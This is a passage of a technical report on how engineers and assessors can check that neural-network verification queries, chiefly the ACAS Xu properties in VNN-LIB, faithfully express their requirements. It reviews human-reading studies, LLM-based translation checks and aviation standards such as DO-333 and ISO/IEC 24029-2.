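Random tests can also miss errors that appear only in unusual cases. In the experiment with 188 machine-written specifications, seven were wrong or too strict after a language model had reviewed them, and the random tests caught only two of these. Three of the other five were wrong only in unusual cases that the tests happened not to include.

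Tests check only the properties that someone wrote. Property 1, for example, doesn't forbid an unnecessary turn, and if no other property does, there is no query about unnecessary turns to test.

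## Can people find errors by reading a specification?

The simplest way to check a specification is to have somebody read it. Property 1 is quick to read, but the image robustness property that Cordeiro and colleagues describe is a couple of thousand lines long.

Specifications for image classifiers are long because they list every pixel separately. Daggitt and colleagues point out that even a toy task, recognizing handwritten digits, has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB has no variable for a whole image, so every pixel needs a declaration, a lower bound and an upper bound, which take 2,352 lines at one line each. Reading them at two seconds a line would take well over an hour, and the reader wouldn't be able to tell from them which digit the image shows.

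A script normally writes such a file, so mistakes often affect every pixel in the same way and show up in a short sample. For example, if a query should allow changes of 8/255, the two bounds on a typical pixel should be 16/255 apart before normalization. A sample won't reveal a contradiction that affects only a few pixels. According to the Vehicle manual, one property often becomes many queries "in a non-obvious manner", so a reader also has to know how to combine the answers.

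### How well people read formal rules

Short specifications are hard to check too. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested 62 people on signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about what must happen during given intervals of time. Each participant saw 30 maps of a capture-the-flag game, each with a set of rules for a robot, and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. The three possible answers were that every such plan would win, that some would lose, and that no plan could obey the rules. The last case resembles a vacuous property.

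Participants answered correctly 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among three answers. They were usually right when the rules guaranteed a win and usually wrong when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. A reviewer with the same habit would tend to approve specifications that lead to false proofs.

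People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between rules shown as formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees, though participants preferred the English.

*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) was a follow-up study with 55 people that tried to make readers work harder. Two groups had to draw example paths for the robot before answering, and one of them also learned whether each path obeyed the rules. There were only two possible answers this time, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

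| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the rules they were supposed to illustrate.

Both experiments asked people to foresee everything that a set of rules permits. Explaining what a single formula means is easier. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) found this for linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of states with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

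| Group | Wrong when describing a formula in English | Wrong when writing a formula from English |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| Students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, also found that writing formulas was harder than reading them. Groups that already knew the logic described 16% to 20% of formulas wrongly, and beginners 39% to 48%. Reviewers therefore have an easier job than authors, but still make many mistakes.

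Some of these mistakes are very common. In the 2022 group, nine of 11 students misread "red until green" as meaning that green might never come on. The project began after a research talk whose introduction to the logic contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

Engineers disagree about how hard formal notation is to understand. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results* (2023), conducted at Bosch, 44% of participants rated it as hard and 34% as easy. These ratings are weak evidence of who would catch an error, since the trained readers were confident in their wrong answers.

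### Are network properties easier to read?

A typical network property gives each input a range, which makes it simpler than temporal logic in some ways. The property concerns a single moment, so there is no "until" to misread. A reader can check the distance limit without thinking about the speed limit. The verifier also considers every input the property allows, which is the kind of work the capture-the-flag participants failed at. The reader only has to judge whether the property matches the requirement.

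Other errors are harder to spot. A line about `X2` gives no name or unit, and the output lines describe bad behavior instead of good. If the author forgot a limit, the reader has to notice that a line is missing. Relative positions also cause trouble. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic learned to query the behavior of a simulated car, but some mixed up "behind" and "in front of", unsure whether the car was behind another one or had another one behind it. The two relative angles in ACAS Xu could cause similar confusion.

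No published study appears to have tested readers on neural network properties, so the percentages above are only a warning. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes an experiment that would suit such properties well. People and language models would read five specifications in each of two formal languages, plus one specification with a deliberately wrong clause. Readers who answer from memory instead of reading the text should miss that clause. The experiment has no results yet.

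### One query in real units

The following query contains a mistake. It is meant to express property 3, which forbids the output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and flying towards the ownship.

```
(assert (and (>= X0 -0.303531) (<= X0 -0.298553)))
(assert (and (>= X1 -0.000167) (<= X1  0.000167)))
(assert (and (>= X2  0.008611) (<= X2  0.008727)))
(assert (and (>= X3  0.3)      (<= X3  0.5)))
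(assert (and (>= X4  0.3)      (<= X4  0.5)))
(assert (and (<= Y0 Y1) (<= Y0 Y2) (<= Y0 Y3) (<= Y0 Y4)))
```

Few people would find the error by reading these lines. A short program can convert the bounds back to real units, but the result depends on whose constants the program uses.

| Part of the query | Converted with the network's constants | Converted with the author's constants |
|---|---|---|
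| distance | 1,500 to 1,800 ft | 1,500 to 1,800 ft |
| angle to the intruder | −0.001 to 0.001 radians | −0.06 to 0.06 radians |
| intruder's heading | 0.054 to 0.055 radians | 3.10 to 3.14 radians |
| ownship speed | 980 to 1,200 ft/s | 980 to 1,200 ft/s |
| intruder speed | 960 to 1,200 ft/s | 960 to 1,200 ft/s |
| what counts as a violation | clear of conflict has the lowest score, or ties for it | the same |

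The heading in the middle column reveals the mistake, because it has the intruder flying in almost the same direction as the ownship. As in the earlier example, the author mistook radians for degrees and divided both angles by 360 instead of 2π. The program that produced the last column multiplied the results by 360, which cancelled the error and reproduced the numbers in the requirement exactly.

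The same thing happens with other errors, as the next table shows for five of the faults planted in property 1 in the previous section.

| Fault | Converted independently | Converted with the author's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Raw threshold | a score above about 561,000 | a score above 1,500, as intended |
| Raw distance | more than 3 billion feet | 55,948 to 60,760 feet, as intended |
| Condition not negated | violation: a score of at most 1,500 | the same |
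| Swapped bounds | ownship speed at least 1,200 and at most 1,145 ft/s | the same |
| Wrong output | the score of weak left | the score of clear of conflict, as intended |

An independent conversion reveals all five errors, but a conversion that relies on the author's own assumptions hides three of them. The constants and the order of the outputs should therefore come from the deployed software or the training code. Readers can spot the missing negation only because the table is labeled as a list of violations. Without that label, "a score of at most 1,500" looks like the requirement.

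It is uncertain how many readers would notice the errors even in a good table. The English text in Siu and colleagues' experiment didn't measurably help, but it only replaced symbols with words. Converting the bounds adds information the query doesn't contain, so it may help more. Siu and colleagues suggest countering readers' tendency to approve by showing them several specifications and asking which one is right. A reviewer of property 3 could receive two tables, one with an altered limit, and pick the one that fits the requirement.

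### Sentences, plots and scenes

A program can also insert the converted values into a sentence template: "Whenever the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, …, the network must not give clear of conflict the lowest score." Because the program takes every value from the query, the sentence describes the query as written, even if the author meant something else. The sentence should mention all five inputs, even those without a limit, so that readers can notice a forgotten limit. For property 1, it would include "in any direction and on any heading".

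NASA's FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, works in the other direction. Engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English called FRETish, and, as Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, describe, the tool translates them into temporal logic for other programs to analyze. Reviewers can then read the sentence that produced the formula. In a similar style, property 3 might read:

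> When intruderAhead & intruderApproaching, the network shall always satisfy !clearOfConflict.

The exclamation mark means "not". This is much easier to check than the query, but the numbers are now in the definitions of `intruderAhead` and `intruderApproaching`, where an author can still confuse degrees with radians. Newcomb and Ochoa don't list VNN-LIB among FRET's output formats, so a team would have to connect the two itself.

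FRETish is one of many controlled natural languages. *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (2026), a review of the field, describes them as a compromise between ordinary language, which anyone can read, and formal notation, which is unambiguous. However, Newcomb and Ochoa point out that engineers need training to write the sentences and interpret the resulting formulas.

A plot can show the size and position of a region at a glance. Seen from above, the intruder positions in the correct property 3 form a patch 300 feet long and about 200 feet wide. In the faulty query, the patch is just as long but only three or four feet wide, which looks wrong immediately. The plot shows only two of the five inputs, so it needs arrows for the headings and labels for the speeds. Plots work less well for images, where changes of 2/255 and 8/255 are both hard to see, so printing the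 radius as a number is more useful.

Examples near the edge of a region can reveal things that a table of limits doesn't. For example, property 3 has a one-sided heading limit, and a reader who sees encounters with headings of 179 and −179 degrees side by side will probably ask why only one counts. Hurley and colleagues recommend investigating whether software should show people such edge cases automatically. That seems sensible, because many of their participants' own examples broke the rules.

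When the verifier returns sat, a program can draw the counterexample, showing both aircraft, an arrow for each heading and the advisory the system would issue. This would help a reader who mixes up the two angles. For the faulty query, both arrows would point the same way. The drawing code needs its own test, because a wrong sign on an angle would show an intruder on the right when it is on the left.

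### When a language model writes the explanation

Language models can write explanations that sound more natural than a template's, and they can also write the formal specification. Newcomb and Ochoa asked six models, all released in 2025, to translate 15 requirements into linear temporal logic, five times each. Depending on the model, 63% to 83% of the formulas were correct. Newer models would probably do better.

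One requirement permits a manual override except under two special conditions. Only 17% of the formulas for it were correct. A typical wrong formula can be paraphrased as "if neither condition applies, the override is permitted". This doesn't restrict the override when one of the conditions does apply, so a system that always allowed it would pass. Newcomb and Ochoa warn that such formulas look plausible at first.

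The models also explained each formula, and Newcomb and Ochoa found the explanations of the difficult formulas helpful. But a model that has just read the requirement could easily explain the faulty formula as "override is allowed except under these conditions", which is fluent and matches what the engineer meant but misdescribes the formula.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by splitting the work between two models. The first translates the formal text into English without seeing the requirement, and the second compares that translation with the requirement. In one example, a program was supposed to remove the first element of a list. The first model translated the specification as keeping "all elements except the last one", and the second detected the difference.

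They tested the method on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements, some faithful and some not. Each score below is the average of the percentage of faithful statements accepted and the percentage of unfaithful ones rejected.

| Formal language | One model sees both texts | The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common mismatches | Translation without seeing the requirement, then comparison |
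|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 79.7 | 83.2 | 87.9 |
| Isabelle | 81.5 | 85.3 | 91.3 |
| Rocq | 79.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 |
| Dafny | 84.0 | 88.9 | 93.1 |

Letting the first model see the requirement lowered the score by 0.8 to 3.0 points, so the echo effect was modest in this test. In a variant where the second model also saw the formal text, the gain from translating back was up to 27 points for the weakest judge and disappeared for the strongest.

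The method accepted more than one in ten of the unfaithful Lean statements and rejected between 8% and 22% of the faithful statements, depending on the language. The benchmark contains textbook programs and competition mathematics but no network queries.

A network query would create further difficulties. The first model would be given that `X2` lies between 0.008611 and 0.008727, which it could not interpret without the normalization constants. If the author supplied them, the model would describe an approaching intruder. It would also need to be told that the query describes violations. Because the ACAS Xu properties are widely published, a model might recognize property 3 and repeat its usual description without having been shown the requirement. A deliberately wrong limit, like the wrong clause in the planned reading experiment, would test for this.

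The wording of a translation can also change the result of a check. *Fidelity Probes for Specification--Code Alignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model judged whether written specifications agreed with 90 facts about when programs take certain actions. The specifications passed for 22.2% of the facts when a template turned the facts into questions, and for 44.4% when a language model reworded the questions. The higher figure doesn't show that the reworded questions were more accurate, because rewording can change a question's meaning.

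Another way to check a translation is to turn it back into a formula. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, did this with 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A model translated each rule into a formula, the formula into English and the English into a second formula. A solver then checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. A separate language model measured 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning in the rules that failed as in those that passed.

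Amrollahi and colleagues note that passing the round trip doesn't prove a translation is correct, because both formulas can contain the same error. The faulty query for property 3 would pass. A careful model would write "a heading of 0.054 to 0.055 radians", which anyone could turn back into the original bounds. The round trip would usefully confirm that the English leaves nothing out, but it wouldn't reveal that the intruder should have been flying the other way. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out that software alone can't settle whether a formula is right, because only the user knows the intended meaning.

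## What should an assessor ask to see?

An assessor usually arrives after the specification and the proof are finished. The developer can hand over a log that ends in "unsat", but the log contains no evidence that anybody checked the property itself. Several standards give the assessor grounds to ask for that evidence, though they leave most of the details open.

### What the standards require

The most direct rule comes from aviation. DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software, and its supplement DO-333 applies when a developer wants formal analysis to replace some of the testing. Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, quotes the rule from the draft supplement, which he helped to write. After someone translates a requirement into formal notation, a review or an analysis should show that the formal statement is a "conservative representation" of the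 original, meaning that whatever is true of the formal version is also true of the original.

Joyce's example is a power switch that responds to inputs x, y and z. Two simplified models leave out y. Both correctly imply that the power stays on after x until the next z. One of them also implies that the power stays off after z until the next x, which isn't true of the real system, so that model isn't conservative.

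For a network property, every input that the requirement covers must meet the precondition, and every output that the requirement forbids must count as a violation. Otherwise, the query can produce a false proof. The query may cover extra inputs or forbid extra outputs, which can cause false alarms, but an unsat result still proves the requirement.

| Query | Conservative? |
|---|---|
| pixel ranges that include every image a moving camera could record, and many it couldn't | yes |
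| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 for a yes/no input that the network receives as 0 or 1 | yes |
| property 3 with 0.06 radians mistaken for degrees | no, the region is too narrow |
| property 4 with one published speed range, when the requirement meant the other | no, the two ranges don't overlap |
| property 1 normalized with a mean of 19,791 ft, when the network uses 19,791.091 | no, the region starts about an inch too late |
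| a query about exact arithmetic, for a network that rounds | not without a further argument |

The missing inch is harmless in practice, and the author can remove the problem by lowering the bound slightly.

The rule doesn't specify how to demonstrate that a statement is conservative, which was one of Joyce's worries. According to a note in the draft, a large gap between the informal statement and the notation may make review difficult. Joyce says the drafters left such questions open because they wanted to stay "technology neutral". That is a fair defense, since detailed rules written in 2011 for particular notations would hardly have fitted VNN-LIB. The standard also takes the system requirements as given, so a faithful translation of a mistaken requirement would satisfy it.

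*Transition from Requirements Review Checklist* (2022), a third-party checklist based on these standards, reduces the objective to one question, "Is requirements formalization correct?" It is hard to be more precise because, as VALU3S's *Formal Requirements Validation* explains, engineers can check a design against its properties but have no comparably clear criterion for the properties themselves. NASA expected developers to need guidance beyond DO-333 and commissioned the worked examples in Cofer and Miller's *DO-333 Case Studies*, which are based on a flight guidance system.

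*Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC 24029-2, 2023) requires clearly defined attributes for the set of possible inputs, which it calls the domain, and recommends that a robustness specification put bounds on those attributes. It also requires a criterion for stability, meaning that the output stays the same when the input changes, to define at least the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property.

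A query with the wrong radius can meet all these requirements, because the clauses on domains and stability don't mention units or normalization. If an author applies a radius of 8/255 to normalized pixels, the ranges are well defined but describe a smaller region than the author intended.

Another of the standard's rules is more helpful here. Anyone who compares the stability of two networks must use the same domain for both. Suppose one network's normalization divides by 0.25 and the other's by 0.2. A radius of 0.1255 after normalization then corresponds to 8/255 before normalization for the first network and 6.4/255 for the second, so using 0.1255 in both queries would break the rule.

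The standard itself appears to contain an inverted condition. It defines sensitivity as how much the output varies when the inputs change, but a note below the definition describes a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs" when the input changes are informative.

### Aviation rules still in draft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a concept paper with guidance on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. EASA (2026) proposed a new issue, open for comment until August 12, that adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no person present. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a collaboration with Collins Aerospace, investigated where formal methods could support the design assurance of machine learning systems.

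The regulations are unfinished. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March, that the agency had still not responded to them in September, and that a second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. EASA's framework sets objectives without prescribing tools, so an applicant has to propose a way to show that a property matches its requirement, and the assessor has to judge whether that method is good enough.

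The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft and gives a later target of December 31, 2026. A companion report on use cases is due in June 2027.

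The draft's most relevant idea is the "machine learning constituent", which combines one or more models with the data processing they need to run. Developers must assure the combination as a single entity. If the final text keeps this definition, a proof about an ONNX file that takes normalized values will cover only part of the constituent, and the developer will also have to account for the code that converts feet to those values. The document's first issue applies only to networks that learn from labeled examples and stop learning before deployment. It also excludes the two most demanding assurance levels for aircraft, A and B.

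### One property, from words to verdict

NASA (2024) identifies the evidence needed to assure machine-learnt components in aircraft, which is a much larger task than checking one property. For property 1, an assessor could ask for a record with eight items:

| Item | What it contains for property 1 | Mistakes it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement in words | the encounters and the behavior that the engineers had in mind, with a date before the query's | a proof of a different or weaker claim |
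| Statement in real units | the limits of 55,947.691 ft, 1,145 ft/s and 60 ft/s, any angles, and a score of at most 1,500 | a wrong or missing limit |
| Source of every constant | where each limit, mean and range came from, as well as the output order and the rule that the lowest score wins | guessed constants, swapped outputs, reversed scores |
| Generated query | the file that the verifier read, and the command that produced it | a missing negation, "and" for "or", a parameter with the wrong value |
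| Model file | its hash, its format version and its place among the 45 networks | the wrong network of the right shape |
| Preprocessing code | the version in the aircraft, with its output for a few encounters | constants that differ from those in the specification |
| Test results | each case, with the expected and actual answers | an empty region, a wrong variable |
| Verdict | the answer for every query and network, with the verifier's version, settings and time limit | a timeout counted as a proof, answers combined wrongly |

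Alberti and colleagues write that a complete specification should ideally be unambiguous about the transformations applied to an input. The record makes those transformations clear even when the query format has no place for them.

Some answers to the third item may be weak. The limit of 55,947.691 feet, for example, was probably chosen only because it normalizes to the round number 0.6, which is a poor reason for a safety limit. If the operational requirement started at nine nautical miles, or about 54,685 feet, the query would leave more than 1,200 feet unchecked, even though every conversion in it was correct.

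The model file needs particular care because a VNN-LIB query doesn't identify it. The only evidence of which file the verifier read may be a line in a script. Roy and colleagues also stress that a verification record needs both the ONNX version and the VNN-LIB version, which people sometimes omit.

If the hash in the record matches the hash of the file in the aircraft, the two files are the same. The assessor still has to confirm that it is the right file for the property. Property 10 applies when the previous advisory was strong left and 20 seconds remain. A tester can put the aircraft's software into that situation, see which file it loads and compare the hashes. This would expose the confusion between files 4_5 and 5_4. For a property that applies to all 45 networks, a program can count the distinct hashes in the record. It would find only one if a script had loaded the same file for all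 45 verdicts.

Hashes can't match if the developer converts the network to another format for the aircraft, or merges several networks into one file for verification. The next best evidence is a comparison of both versions' scores on many recorded encounters. This would also reveal if someone had verified the version of ACAS Xu with the other kind of input. The comparison is weaker evidence than a matching hash, because the two versions might still differ on encounters nobody tried.

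*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that some of the counterexample files submitted to the competition lacked the network's output or gave one that differed from the organizers' own calculation. The organizers ignored all the recorded outputs and recalculated them from the inputs. A record of a counterexample should therefore contain the input at full precision and name the software that ran the network, so that an assessor can do the same.

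### Cheap checks first

A single ACAS Xu query can run into a ten-minute time limit, so it makes sense to look for mistakes before starting the proof. The times below are rough estimates for one property of a network with five inputs.

| Check | Time | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes match, versions are present, and no lower bound exceeds its upper bound | seconds | a program |
| Find the constants and the output order in the deployed or training code | about an hour, once per network family | a person |
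| Convert the bounds to real units and compare them with the physical limits | seconds | a program |
| Run known inputs and outputs through the query | seconds, after an hour of writing them | a person, then a program |
| Run the verifier without the output lines and on test networks | minutes | a program |
| Compare the limits in real units with the requirement | 10 to 30 minutes | a person |
| Write a second version of the query and compare the two | several hours | a second person, then a solver |
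| Replay a counterexample, if the proof attempt returns one | minutes | a program, then a person |

The assessor finds the constants early, even though this takes longer than some of the later checks, because the conversion to real units is useless if the constants are wrong.

A program can do any check that compares two recorded values, such as two hashes or an expected and an actual answer. The developer can rerun these checks whenever somebody retrains the network or edits the preprocessing code. A person has to decide whether the limits express the requirement, whether the test cases are good, and whether a surprising limit has an acceptable reason, because a program can't judge these from the query alone.

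### Should the reviewer see the author's version?

Aviation reviewers already treat independent verification as a separate question. The *Transition from Requirements Review Checklist* has one line on whether algorithms are accurate and another on whether somebody has independently verified that they are.

The strictest approach for a specification is the second encoding described earlier, in which another person works only from the requirement and the deployed preprocessing code. Hiding the author's numbers is probably more important than hiding the wording, because wrong constants can make a faulty query look exactly right, whereas hiding the requirement from a translating language model brought only a small gain.

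Writing the second version of property 1 requires deriving ten input bounds and one threshold. The ten ACAS Xu properties share their normalization constants and output order, so later properties take less time than the first. Resolving disagreements between the two versions may take longer than writing the second one, even though some disagreements will be harmless.

The rule about conservative representations can reduce this work. Let A stand for the constraints in the author's query and R for those in the reviewer's. Instead of looking for every difference, the solver looks only for a combination of inputs and outputs that meets

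R(x, y) and not A(x, y)

An assessor can ask for a search for cases that the reviewer's version of the property counts as violations and the author's doesn't. If no such case exists, a proof of the author's property also proves the reviewer's, and any remaining differences can only cause false alarms. Searching only in this direction assumes that the reviewer's version is right. If the reviewer forgot half of the intended encounters, the search could find nothing, whether the author forgot them too or included them correctly. Searching in both directions would reveal the difference if the author had included them.

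Full independence is easiest to justify when a proof replaces tests, or when a false proof could hide a dangerous fault. For other properties, the reviewer can derive the constants, the output order and a plain description of a violation from the original sources before opening the author's file. These steps prevent the most mistakes for the least effort.

### Thousands of queries

One pipeline generated all 1,054 specifications in the safeNLP benchmark, so nobody has to write eight items by hand for each one. The constants, preprocessing code and form of the requirement need only one review, and a script can fill in the rest. The fast automated checks can run on every file.

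People can then read a random sample. If 5% of the files are visibly wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one of the 1,054 files is wrong, the chance is less than 6%. Sampling is therefore a good way to find mistakes in the script, but the automated checks have to catch isolated ones, such as a contradiction that affects a single unusual image.

An assessor should also ask how many queries the developers discarded as too easy, and ask to see a few of them, because a loose threshold or a missing negation may have made them easy.

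### Confidential models

A company may refuse to hand over its network. Alberti and colleagues mention that companies have used CAISAR on cases that aren't public. But an assessor can do much of the work without the network. Checking known inputs and outputs, searching for an empty region and comparing the query with a second one need only the specification and the preprocessing. The assessor can also build test networks independently, since they replace the real one.

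The final verdict, the hash and the replay of counterexamples all require the real network. The company can produce them on its own computers while the assessor watches, using encounters that the assessor chose and didn't disclose beforehand. A hash identifies the file without revealing its contents. The assessor must still trust that the company calculated the hash from the file that goes into the aircraft, unless the assessor can supervise that step too.

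### Boxes ticked without understanding

A reviewer who doesn't understand normalization can answer "yes" to "Is requirements formalization correct?" in a second. Longer checklists don't necessarily help, because they offer more boxes to tick. It is better to ask for an answer that the reviewer can only get by doing the work:

- What distance does 0.6 stand for, and which line of the aircraft's code confirms it?
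- Describe one encounter just inside the region and one just outside it.
- Give a set of five scores that the query counts as a violation.

A reviewer can copy these answers from the author's documents too, so the assessor should occasionally change the question or ask about a different property. The assessor can also slip a query with a known fault into the batch. If nobody reports the fault, the review needs repeating. Reporting it shows only that the reviewer catches that kind of fault. For example, a reviewer who finds an error in the distance limit might still miss a swapped output.
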